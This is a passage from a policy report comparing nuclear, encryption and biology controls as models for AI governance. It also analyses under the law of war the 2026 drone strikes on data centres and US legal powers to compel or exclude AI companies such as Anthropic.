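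Hatz accepts most of these differences but thinks the comparison is still useful, partly because it shows what will not work. She cites Baker's argument that checking compliance with an AI agreement might be no harder than with a nuclear one if inspectors concentrate on chips. That may be true for an agreement on computing power, but not for one on what countries do with their models.

### Encryption on the munitions list

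Until 1996, US law treated most encryption as a military item. A company needed a licence from the State Department to export it, and the National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes, advised on the decision. The controls covered software and source code as well as machines. Americans could use any encryption they liked within the United States.

From 1992, companies could usually export mass-market software if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. There are 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible 40-bit keys, which an intelligence agency could search easily. There are 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys. Netscape, which made an early web browser, therefore offered a 128-bit version in the United States and a 40-bit version for foreign customers.

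Ordinary people soon had enough computing power to break the weaker version. In 1995 a French student used about 120 computers to find the key to a 40-bit Netscape message in eight days. In 1998 a civil liberties group built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in under three days. By then the export limits were exposing foreign customers to criminals as well as to American intelligence agencies.

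In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which was meant to give people stronger encryption in telephones and other devices while preserving the government's access. Each chip used an 80-bit key, and the government would keep a copy of it in two halves, held by two agencies. Police with legal permission to tap a call could ask for both halves. Companies did not have to use the chip, and few customers wanted it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that a user could forge the data that identified the key. The check on that data was only 16 bits long, so a computer could find a forgery that passed by trying random values. The user would then have strong encryption that the police could not decrypt. The government had largely abandoned the chip by 1996.

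In November 1996, *Executive Order 13026* (Clinton, 1996) moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. Encryption designed for military use stayed on the munitions list. The Code of Federal Regulations shows that the Justice Department joined the State, Defense and Energy departments and the arms control agency in reviewing export licences, which gave law enforcement a say in those decisions.

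The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) put the new system into effect at the end of December. Companies could export 56-bit encryption products for up to two years if they promised to develop key recovery, a way for someone other than the user to unlock the data. The government was still trying to get access to people's keys, so the transfer loosened its control less than it seemed to.

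### Whether code is speech

Daniel J. Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper that explained it. The State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that programmers use source code to express ideas, and that requiring a licence therefore meant requiring government permission to speak.

Bernstein won in the trial court, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals agreed with him by two votes to one. The majority objected especially to the licensing process, in which officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline and did not have to defend a refusal in court. The government had argued that it was controlling what the software did, not the ideas in it.

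The ruling is a weaker precedent than people often assume. The court withdrew it a few months later so that a larger group of judges could hear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before that hearing. In a separate case in 2000, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules were lawful. The Supreme Court has never settled the question.

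Earlier, in 1979, the government got a court order to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case when other publications printed similar information, so the courts never made a final ruling on the automatic secrecy of the 1946 Act either.

Model weights are harder to describe as speech than source code is, because programmers read source code to learn how something works, while nobody can learn much by reading billions of numbers. The Ninth Circuit panel also expressly declined to decide whether the First Amendment protects object code, the version of a program that machines run and people rarely read. Weights are closer to object code than to Bernstein's program. However, researchers publish weights so that others can test their claims, and a court might protect that exchange.

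A law on publishing model weights would have a better chance in court if it covered only models that had shown a specific dangerous ability in tests. It would also need to give officials a short deadline to decide and allow a quick appeal to a judge. A rule requiring permission for every large model would repeat the features that the judges disliked in Bernstein's case.

### What the encryption controls cost and delayed

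The government largely gave up restricting encryption exports in January 2000. Companies could export encryption of any strength to most private customers after one technical review, and people could post source code online if they notified the government. The government was under pressure to change the rules because foreign companies already sold strong encryption, online shops needed it, and many members of Congress supported looser rules. The court cases added to this pressure.

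The controls probably delayed the spread of strong encryption in everyday products by several years. During that time, American intelligence agencies could read messages that strong encryption might otherwise have protected. The public cannot judge how useful this was, because the results are secret.

The cost to American companies is also uncertain. Industry estimates of lost sales ran to tens of billions of dollars, but the companies had an incentive to overestimate. The damage to security outlasted the controls. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak export versions of encryption from the 1990s, and that an attacker could trick a modern browser into using them.

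The controls did not stop determined people from sharing code. Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and it spread abroad over the internet. Federal officials investigated his role for about three years but did not charge him. In 1995 MIT Press printed the program's full source code as a book, which readers could lawfully take abroad and scan back into a computer.

Like PGP, model weights are easy to copy. A model with 50 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 100 gigabytes and fits on a cheap portable drive. That is too much data to print in a book, as was done with PGP's source code, but the weights can be moved without printing them. They also have broad civilian uses, as PGP does, and a regulator has no practical way to check every computer for a copy.

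AI depends more on scarce inputs than cryptography did. In the 1990s an ordinary computer could run strong encryption, but the largest AI models need expensive servers, and chip controls can limit access to them.

The consequences of failed controls also differ. Strong encryption mostly made people safer once it spread, though it made some police investigations harder. An AI model that can break into hospital networks may do more harm than good if it spreads before hospitals repair their systems. Although the history of encryption is good evidence that controls on copies fail, it is weak evidence that the results will be harmless. Vermeer advises caution about using encryption controls as a guide for controlling AI that is easy to obtain and could do great harm.

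The government also made poor use of the delay its controls caused. For much of the 1990s, it tried to keep encryption weak, when companies could have used that time to protect their customers.

### Biology after the bird flu papers of 2011

In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, reported that they had modified H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The US government had helped pay for the work. A federal advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. Supporters of publication argued that health officials needed the results to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses.

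The board had no power to stop the journals. After a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured full publication, the board reversed its advice on revised versions of both papers in March 2012, and they appeared within months. The Dutch government went further than the American one and required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his paper to *Science*.

The dispute showed that officials had started too late, since they could only argue about who should read the results of finished experiments. In March 2012 the US government therefore adopted a policy requiring funding agencies to look for dangerous projects earlier. It covered seven types of experiment with 15 listed pathogens and toxins. A 2014 policy gave universities their own duties, and from 2014 to 2017 the government paused funding for some experiments on influenza and coronaviruses.

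In 2024 the Biden administration combined the rules for dual-use research with those for pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* says the new policy was due to start on 6 May 2025. The day before, Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. In the order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), he blamed Biden for allowing dangerous research with too little oversight.

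### The 2026 funding ban

The replacement policy, dated 20 July 2026 (United States Government, 2026), came more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could seriously harm society by, for example, making a pathogen more harmful, easier to spread or harder to treat. It replaces a list of pathogens with a judgement about risk, so it can apply to any pathogen.

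In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomes the ban on dangerous gain-of-function research and says it covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. He also likes the policy's flexibility, because no list can cover everything researchers might try.

Other scientists think the rules are too vague. Huxiu (2026), a Chinese news site, quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long supported stricter oversight but fears that the policy could be either too loose or too strict. It also reports that about half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe laboratories and training instead of banning work that could help in an outbreak. These objections have some merit, since a researcher who cannot tell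 what the rules forbid may avoid useful work.

The policy is only partly in effect. One passage gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. Jones Day (2026) summarised the policy on 17 November without mentioning any agency guidance, and none appears to have come out by early December. The research that NIH, the main federal funder of medical research, has identified as potentially dangerous stays on hold until agencies issue the guidance.

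Once the system is running, researchers must state in writing whether their project could be dangerous. If it could, a single independent body reviews it before an agency funds it. The body may also check up to 25 percent of the projects that researchers declare safe each year. At that rate, a laboratory that makes one false declaration a year would have a 68 percent chance (1 − 0.75^4) of having at least one of them checked in four years. If the body checks only 5 percent, the chance falls to about 19 percent. The policy sets no minimum, so the deterrent depends on how many checks the body has the resources to do. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

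A company that takes no federal money can continue this research. The government encourages it to follow similar rules and warns that it may have trouble getting federal money later. According to the document, stopping all such research in the United States would require a new law.

### What biology's controls offer for AI

Biology falls between nuclear energy and encryption on the four points. Dangerous experiments need samples, equipment and skilled people, but these are far more common than plutonium. Researchers can copy genetic data and written methods as easily as software, though turning them into a living pathogen takes laboratory work. The same research has high civilian value because it can lead to vaccines. Inspectors can visit a laboratory and read its records, but they cannot remove scientists' knowledge of published methods.

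The grant system would not transfer well to frontier AI, because the leading developers get most of their money from investors and customers. Government contracts could carry similar conditions, but a developer can turn down a contract more easily than a university laboratory can give up its grants.

The timing of the review is a more useful lesson for AI. Reviewers who wait until a model is finished face the same problem the board faced in 2011, because the dangerous thing already exists and someone may steal it. A review before training would avoid this, but AI developers may not know which skills a model will gain, whereas biologists can often say what an experiment is meant to produce. A sensible compromise is to check the developer's security before training and test the model for dangerous skills before release.

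The 2026 policy also has a gap in its coverage of AI in biology. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including the development of biological design models, unless a foreign organisation or person of concern takes part. The rules apply when someone proposes to make the designed organism in a federally funded laboratory. This protects much harmless research, but it does not cover someone who uses such a model and then works somewhere without federal funding. The White House plans to set up a group to monitor AI in biology.

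Vermeer thinks the nuclear approach may suit dangerous AI systems that need large resources and physical equipment, while the approach to genetic engineering is a better guide for dangerous systems that many people can obtain. A frontier model can belong to both kinds, because it is hard to train but easier to run.

| Case | Tool | Condition that made it work | Best use for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
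| Nuclear | Government ownership of the material | The government had built the plants and already held the stock | Weapons systems, not commercial models |
| Nuclear | Licences for private reactors | Reactors are large, fixed sites that owners cannot easily hide | The largest data centres |
| Nuclear | Compulsory insurance with a liability cap | Companies would not build without the cap | Insurance for frontier developers, without the cap |
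| Nuclear | International accounting and inspection | The material is scarce and measurable, and countries gained civilian technology by accepting inspection | Counting advanced chips |
| Cryptography | Export limits based on strength | They worked only while a few American companies supplied most products and foreign ones were scarce | Short delays for closed models |
| Cryptography | One review before export, then mostly free sale | Officials accepted that strong products would spread | Testing the most capable models before release |
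| Biology | Conditions on research grants | Laboratories depended on federal money | Government contracts and publicly funded research |
| Biology | Review before an experiment begins | Researchers could foresee the danger and reported it honestly | Security checks before training, followed by tests before release |

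## Systems shared by soldiers and civilians, and the law of war

Armed forces share satellites, airliners and now data centres with civilians. Under the law of war, an enemy may attack a shared facility if it contributes to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage, however the facility's own country classifies it. On the public evidence, Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres in March 2026 were probably unlawful, because nobody has shown that any military was using them. The same data centres could become lawful targets if a military started using them.

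### Satellite navigation

The US military designed the Global Positioning System (GPS) for its own forces and launched the first satellite in 1978. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing 269 people. President Reagan then promised that civilian aircraft could use GPS free of charge once the system was ready. The military kept a more accurate signal for itself and deliberately added an error to the civilian one, which could make a position wrong by about 100 metres.

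The deliberate error in civilian GPS signals was meant to deny enemies precise navigation, but it also hampered American users. During the 1991 Gulf War, the military switched it off because it had too few military receivers and many soldiers carried civilian ones. Later in the decade, the Coast Guard broadcast corrections that cancelled most of the error for ships near US shores, so one part of the government was paying to undo the work of another. Bill Clinton ended the practice in May 2000, and civilian receivers immediately became several times more accurate. By then the military had shown that it could deny the signal in one region without affecting it elsewhere.

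Since then, policymakers have worried more about civilian dependence on the satellites. Phone networks, banks and power grids use them as clocks, often without their customers knowing it. In February 2020, after the government had provided the service free for decades, Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to help critical infrastructure operators prepare for a loss of satellite navigation and timing. The order did not itself create a backup.

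### Airliners on call

Under the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which dates from 1951, US airlines contract to provide particular aircraft and crews in emergencies. In return, they can compete for the military's peacetime passenger and cargo business. The Pentagon can call up aircraft in three stages, from a regional crisis to a national mobilisation. The airlines still operate the planes, while the military chooses the missions and pays for the flights. The government can also cover war risks that ordinary insurers exclude.

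The Pentagon activated the fleet for the Gulf War in 1990, for the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and for the evacuation of Afghanistan in August 2021. In 2021 it called up 18 aircraft from six airlines. Military planes flew in and out of Kabul, and the airliners carried people onward from bases in other countries.

A cloud company could make a similar promise, reserving some of its chips for a crisis in return for steady government business. But while an airliner on a military mission carries no ordinary passengers, a data centre can run software for an army and a hospital at the same time, so an attack on it would hit both.

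### Commercial satellites and Starlink

In an April 2024 strategy for using commercial space companies, the US Defense Department told the armed forces to build these companies' services into their plans before a crisis. The department offered the companies information about threats, work on international norms, and possible financial protection such as insurance. It said it might use force to defend commercial satellites in some circumstances, but did not promise to. The Space Force has since begun a reserve of commercial satellite services modelled on the airline programme.

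Starlink in Ukraine shows what can happen when a military relies on a company's service without an agreement in advance. SpaceX switched on the satellite internet service in February 2022, soon after a Ukrainian minister publicly asked for it. A Russian cyber attack had just disabled many modems on another satellite network that Ukraine's military used. Ukrainian troops came to rely on Starlink to direct artillery and drones. SpaceX, foreign governments and private donors shared the cost through improvised arrangements, and in October 2022 Elon Musk said the company could not keep paying indefinitely. He had also declined to extend coverage to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships. The Pentagon confirmed a contract for the service only in June 2023.

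| System | Access | Priority | Payment | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Anyone with a receiver; a separate signal for the military | The military can deny the civilian signal in a war zone | US taxpayers | The military runs the satellites; civilian users arrange their own backups |
| Civil Reserve Air Fleet | The military, once it activates a stage | The military, for the committed aircraft | The government pays for flights and offers peacetime business | The government can cover war risks |
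| Commercial space under the 2024 strategy | The military, by contract | Contracts set it before a crisis | The military, as a customer | Threat information and possible insurance; no guarantee of defence |
| Starlink in Ukraine in 2022 | Ukrainian users, within limits that SpaceX set | SpaceX decided | SpaceX, governments and donors | Mainly SpaceX's own security work |

The airline programme has the clearest terms, and they are a good model for a military that rents computing power. But none of these agreements protects a company from attack. In late 2022 a Russian diplomat told a UN committee that commercial satellites used in the war in Ukraine could become legitimate targets. The law of war determines whether he was right about a particular satellite.

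### The test for a military objective

Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a military objective must "make an effective contribution to military action" through its "nature, location, purpose or use", and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the protocol, but Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that the same test binds them as customary law.

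Whether a data centre is a lawful target usually depends on its use, meaning what it does now, and its purpose, meaning what it will do later. It must make a real contribution to military action, but the threshold is fairly low, and a data centre that processes military intelligence easily meets it. One that only stores personnel files for civilian park rangers does not, even though the rangers work for a branch of the US Army. If Amazon has a contract with the Pentagon, an Amazon building is a lawful target only if that particular building serves the military or is going to serve it.

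The second part depends more on the state of the war. An attacker must expect a concrete advantage, not just a possible one. A data centre that trained a military model last year and has no further role fails this part, because destroying it would not affect the model's use. Under the prevailing view, an attacker in doubt must treat the building as civilian.

The law is harder to apply when data is backed up elsewhere. Just Security argues that a strike on one of several data centres that hold the same military data still offers a definite advantage, though a smaller one. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), similarly says that backup arrangements should not affect the assessment of advantage. That is difficult to accept in an extreme case, where a targeting system moves to another city within seconds and the attacker gains almost nothing by destroying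 the building.

### Proportionality and precautions

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack, even on a military objective, if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive" compared with the military advantage the attacker expects. Death, injury and damage to civilian objects count as harm, but inconvenience does not. An attacker could therefore ignore an outage that stopped people from seeing their bank balances for a week, unless it foresaw that people would go hungry because they could not buy food.

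Lawyers disagree about whether the loss of a computer system's function is harm in itself, and whether data is an "object" that the law protects. If data is not, then when an attack destroys a city's property records along with the servers, only the value of the servers counts as harm.

The attacker must also take feasible precautions. If a cyber operation would cut the army off from its data as effectively as destroying the building, the attacker may have to use it instead. The defender's duties include taking feasible steps to protect civilians and their property from the effects of attacks.

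### Dual-use objects and domestic labels

"Dual-use" has another meaning in the law of war, where it describes an object that both soldiers and civilians use. It is not a separate legal category, because every object is either civilian or a military objective. A shared data centre that meets the two-part test is a military objective. A chip's place on an export control list does not affect this classification.

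The United States and Israel disagree with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, about how to treat the civilian part of a shared building. The two states hold that if the building cannot be attacked piece by piece, all of it is a military objective, so its civilian servers do not count in the proportionality assessment. The ICRC says that the servers do count. Both sides agree that the attacker must count people inside and nearby, and patients who would foreseeably die because a hospital's systems failed. The ICRC's view makes more sense for data centres, because the owner of a civilian server usually does not know that an army is using the machine beside it.

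A critical infrastructure label does not change an object's status under the law of war either. The US definition is based on how badly Americans would suffer from a loss, while an enemy has to consider what the building does for the US military. International law gives special protection, with some exceptions, to certain objects, including hospitals, dams and nuclear power stations, but not to data centres.

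A label could still influence the proportionality assessment. If a government announces that a data centre supports hospitals, an attacker will find it harder to claim that it could not foresee the deaths of patients. But an enemy that disregards the law could use the same announcement to choose where an attack would do the most harm.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host US forces. On 1 March its Shahed drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A nearby strike damaged a third facility, in Bahrain. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* attributes that damage to debris, and it is unclear whether Iran was aiming at the facility.

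According to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), the strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and the water used to fight the fires caused more damage. The sites had fences, guards and cameras, which are meant to stop intruders.

AWS divides each region into at least three "availability zones", groups of data centres far enough apart that one accident should not disable every zone. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a copy of AWS's status messages, records that two of the three zones in the Emirates were badly impaired and one zone in Bahrain had lost power.

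Losing a second zone matters far more than losing the first. Suppose three equal zones each run at 60 percent of capacity. If one fails, the other two have to run at 90 percent, which they can manage. If two fail, the last would have to run at 180 percent, so almost half the work could not be done within the region.

Banking and food delivery apps stopped working. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank said its platforms and mobile app were unavailable because of a region-wide disruption but did not directly blame AWS, according to Reuters' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*.

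The damage was much worse than it first seemed. On 2 March AWS expected repairs in Bahrain to take at least a day. In April a second zone there failed, taking the whole region offline. At the end of that month AWS said it would take several months to restore service in both countries (Arab News, *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*). On 15 September it admitted that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirates zones (Markovic 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). AWS said most customers had already moved, using backups where they had them.

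Laws often require local government agencies, banks and hospitals to keep their data inside the country. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* reports that these customers could not move their data abroad and had to wait out the disruption. Governments adopt these laws to keep control of sensitive records. An exception for encrypted emergency copies abroad would preserve most of that control and save the records if every local site were destroyed.

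### What Iran claimed

Iranian state television said that the Revolutionary Guards had attacked data centres "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. On 31 March, state media named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other American companies as future targets, according to NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier*. The Guards later claimed a strike on Amazon in Bahrain and presented it as a response to assassinations (Ynet News' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*). In July they said that cruise missiles had "destroyed" Amazon's central data infrastructure there, although AWS had already lost the region in April. Euronews (2026) had no response to the July claim from Amazon or from Bahraini or US officials.

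NDTV reports that Iran's general position is that any facility in the Middle East that the US military uses for strikes on Iran is a legitimate target. This is close to the legal test, but Iran has not published evidence that the military used these buildings. The other reasons are much weaker, because a country cannot lawfully bomb a building to find out whether it is a military objective, and an assassination does not turn a company's property into one.

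### What lawyers said

Luke Moffet and Alannah Travers, of Queen's University Belfast, took the most definite position. In *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026), they call the Iranian attacks likely war crimes, since nothing indicates that the data centres served military AI or were going to. They add that even if the US military had been using the centres, a drone could not have hit the military's servers without hitting other customers' too, so the attack might have been indiscriminate. This second argument is less secure, because on the US and Israeli view the whole building would then have been a lawful objective, and the question would have been whether the harm to patients and others was excessive.

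Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told Euronews (2026) that the infrastructure was very likely purely civilian and that targeting it was therefore unlawful.

The Just Security analysis gives no final verdict because so little is public. It notes that the Pentagon normally requires cloud companies to keep its data in the United States or on its own premises, so secret files were probably not stored in a commercial building in the Emirates. But armed forces also want computing power close to the fighting to reduce delay, so a military might have used the centres to run AI. The analysis concludes that the strikes broke the ban on attacking civilian objects if no military was using the centres or about to use them.

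The same rules apply to Iran's enemies. Moffet and Travers report that US and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March, and say there is too little information to judge those strikes.

Attacks on data centres have since spread to another war. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, according to Mint's *Decoded*. The sites also housed three supercomputers. Email, payments and navigation failed. Ukraine then struck a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building. Because the building was not yet in use, Ukraine would have to show that it was going to serve the military. *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines the justifications that Russia and Ukraine have offered for such attacks.

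### A hospital, a bank and a targeting system

Suppose a data centre in a country at war keeps a hospital's patient records, runs a bank's payments and hosts an army's targeting system. The hospital has no second site, so it would lose access to its records for three days if the centre were hit. In the table, the enemy knows all this and can attack only with missiles.

| Military share of the computing | Arrangement | Is it a military objective? | Likely result |
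|---|---|---|---|
| None, though the army has a contract with the operator | The army uses other sites | No, unless the army is going to move in | An attack is unlawful |
| 2 percent | Mixed with civilian work; no backup for the targeting system | Yes, the whole building | Depends on how much the targeting system matters and how many patients would probably die |
| 2 percent | Mixed with civilian work; the targeting system moves elsewhere in one minute | Disputed | Probably excessive, since the enemy gains a minute |
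| 40 percent | In its own building on the same campus | The military building only | Lawful if the blast, fire and loss of shared power would not do excessive harm |
| 90 percent | Mixed with civilian work; no backup for the targeting system | Yes, the whole building | Easier to justify if fewer civilians rely on it, but the hospital may still make it excessive |

A targeting system that uses 2 percent of a data center's servers can be worth more to an army than payroll software that uses 40 percent. A larger military share helps justify an attack mainly if it means that fewer civilians depend on the data center.

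The bank hardly affects the outcome unless the failure of its payments would foreseeably injure people. In the ICRC's view, its servers count as damaged property, but the loss of a few million dollars' worth of machines will rarely outweigh the military advantage of disabling a working targeting system. The hospital matters much more, and it can protect its patients by keeping a second copy of its records elsewhere. This also makes the attack easier to justify, because the attacker can expect fewer deaths.

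In a real war the attacker would know far less. Cloud operators move work between buildings automatically, so the targeting system might be in one building at noon and another an hour later. The attacker would need good grounds for believing that the army was using, or would use, the particular building it planned to hit, and not just that the army was somewhere in the company's cloud.

### The UN norm on critical infrastructure

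A different rule covers cyber attacks in peacetime, and under it a country's decision to label AI critical infrastructure has some effect. In 2015 a group of government experts from 20 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states use information technology. Under one of them, a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity, contrary to its obligations under international law, that intentionally damages another country's critical infrastructure or stops it from serving the public. That December, the UN General Assembly endorsed the group's report. A later group confirmed in 2021 that each state decides which of its infrastructure is critical.

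A government that designated AI data centres as critical infrastructure could therefore publicly call a cyber attack on them a breach of the norm. The statement would have political weight, but no legal penalty would back it.

The record is poor. In December 2015, the month of the General Assembly's vote, hackers whom Western governments later linked to Russian military intelligence cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. In 2017 malware called NotPetya, which the same governments blamed on Russia, spread from Ukraine and did an estimated $10 billion of damage worldwide. Russia and Ukraine were already in an armed conflict, so a lawyer could argue that the law of war governed these attacks, but that is little excuse for the harm NotPetya did to shipping and drug companies in countries at peace.

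Other activity falls outside the norm's wording. US agencies have said since 2023 that hackers working for China are hiding in American power, water and transport networks so that they can disrupt those networks in a future crisis. Until the hackers do so, they have arguably damaged nothing. The norm also would not have covered Iran's attacks on Amazon in the Gulf, because it concerns cyber operations and Iran used drones in a war. UNIDIR wants governments and companies to discuss how to protect shared infrastructure in the UN's new permanent forum on information technology and security.

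### Separating military from civilian computing

Moffet and Travers argue that states must physically separate the data centres their armed forces use from those that serve civilians, much as they may not put a munitions factory in a residential area. UNIDIR treats this as an open question. The law requires only "feasible" precautions, and governments can take military needs into account when deciding what is feasible.

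Just Security describes three ways an army can separate its computing from civilian systems. It can stay out of commercial data centres, as South Korea's army has done by building its own. When North Korea attacked that centre in 2017, civilian data was unaffected. An army can rent from a commercial company but keep its equipment apart, for example in the self-contained modules that Amazon supplies to the Pentagon. If neither is possible, it can at least keep its work out of buildings that support hospitals or banks.

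Complete separation is expensive because sharing servers makes cloud computing cheaper. Suppose an army needs 1,000 servers at the height of a battle but only 200 on an average day. In a shared data centre, other customers can use the remaining 800 most of the time. In its own data centre, the army has to pay for all 1,000, or 2,000 if it wants a full second site. It may also fall behind on technology. Israel has argued that commercial clouds gave it computing power and storage it could not have obtained from government data centres alone.

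An army could also place its computing in a neutral country, as Israel reportedly did when it stored intelligence on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands. This keeps the danger away from hospitals at home. But UNIDIR warns that an enemy might then feel compelled to strike well outside the war zone, and people in the neutral country may not know they are at risk.

The third option is the best starting point for most governments. It leaves the army with access to commercial chips and removes the worst combination, a targeting system in the same building as patient records. The operator would need to know which customers provide essential services and keep military work from moving into the buildings that serve them. A critical infrastructure programme could supply the list of those customers. For targeting systems and other work that an enemy would most want to destroy, a separate building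 is worth the cost, since the army would want to guard it more heavily anyway.

Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) argue in *Data Centers at War* that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine the danger to civilians once fighting starts. These decisions cost much less to make before construction than after it.

The United Arab Emirates is now revising such a decision, its plan for a single 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops. In April Iran released a video that threatened the first phase of the project. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports that the project will probably become a network of data centres across the country, possibly with air defences and some underground sites. Reuters could not establish what the changes would cost.

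Spreading the data centres out prevents one attack from disabling them all, but it does not separate military work from civilian work. If the operator let military work run at every site, each could become a lawful target. Air defences also bring military equipment, which an enemy may attack, close to the building. NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears* reports that officials are considering putting the most sensitive data, including military information, underground or inside mountains. This proposal is more useful because, if those sites hold no civilian work, the systems that hospitals and banks run at the ordinary sites will be safer.

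## Government powers to compel or exclude AI companies

The US government can require a company to fill government orders before other customers' orders, and can exclude a company from defence work. It probably cannot make a developer train a kind of model it has never sold. In 2026 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, threatened to compel Anthropic to prioritise its orders and excluded the company from defence work. Two federal courts then reached different results. None of this required AI to be officially classed as critical infrastructure or dual-use technology.

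### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, soon after the Korean War began, so that the president could direct industry towards military needs. Three of its original seven titles remain in use.

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president require a company to accept a contract and fill it before other orders. In a chip shortage, for example, officials could put the army's order for servers ahead of a cloud company's. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. A company that wilfully disobeys can be fined $10,000, and the people responsible can go to prison for a year. If a government order delays other customers' orders, the Act protects the company from their lawsuits.

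Title III lets the government make loans, guarantee them, or promise to buy a factory's output so that investors will pay to build it. The government could use these powers to expand chip production, but not to force anyone to take part.

Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets officials demand information from companies, with subpoenas if necessary. It also allows voluntary agreements, in which competitors cooperate under government supervision and gain a defence against antitrust claims. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order used the information power to make developers report on large models. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in 2024 that would have required quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when Donald Trump revoked the order. Critics said Congress had meant this power for studying industry, not for supervising product safety, but no court settled the question.

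Most of the Act is temporary, though its provisions on voluntary agreements are permanent. The extension in force when the department threatened Anthropic appears to have run only to 30 September 2026, so a developer that receives an order now would first need to check whether Congress has renewed the power behind it.

### Whether the Act could force a developer to change a model

The Act covers services as well as goods, and its definitions are broad enough to include access to an AI model. But under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may refuse an order for something it does not supply, or an order from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale. Because these exceptions are in the rules and not in the Act, an administration could try to change them.

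| Demand | What the developer would have to do | Strength of the government's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Supply an existing model for uses the contract forbids | Drop a contract term | Strongest, though the developer could say the term is one of its regular terms |
| Remove refusals that a model learned in training | Train a replacement | Weaker, because the developer does not sell that version |
| Build a new model to military specifications | Assign researchers and computing power to a new project | Weakest |

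Anthropic's dispute with the department was mainly about the first demand. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the disputed limits on military use as purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department used the model. The company had also relaxed its usual terms for military customers, which would have made it harder to argue that the remaining limits were fixed terms of sale.

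The second demand would go much further. According to the order, Anthropic cannot update a Claude model like ordinary software and must train a replacement. A developer could also argue that the government was forcing it to express views it rejects. No court has decided that free speech question for AI training.

The government has used the Act before to obtain a product that the company had never sold. In 2020 Trump invoked it to make General Motors produce ventilators. But General Motors was already preparing to build them with a specialist manufacturer, so the case did not show whether an unwilling company could refuse.

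### Two laws for excluding a supplier

The Department of War can stop buying from a company whenever a contract allows it. Two laws also let it exclude a supplier as a "supply chain risk", which also affects contractors that use the supplier's products.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on foreign threats to military technology | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
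| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Where a supplier can challenge it | A federal district court | The federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of notice |

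Both laws require the government to consider less intrusive measures. Under section 3252, the defence secretary must also consult procurement officials and explain the decision to Congress. The 2018 law normally gives a supplier notice and a chance to respond, but the secretary can act first if national security urgently requires it.

### How the dispute with Anthropic began

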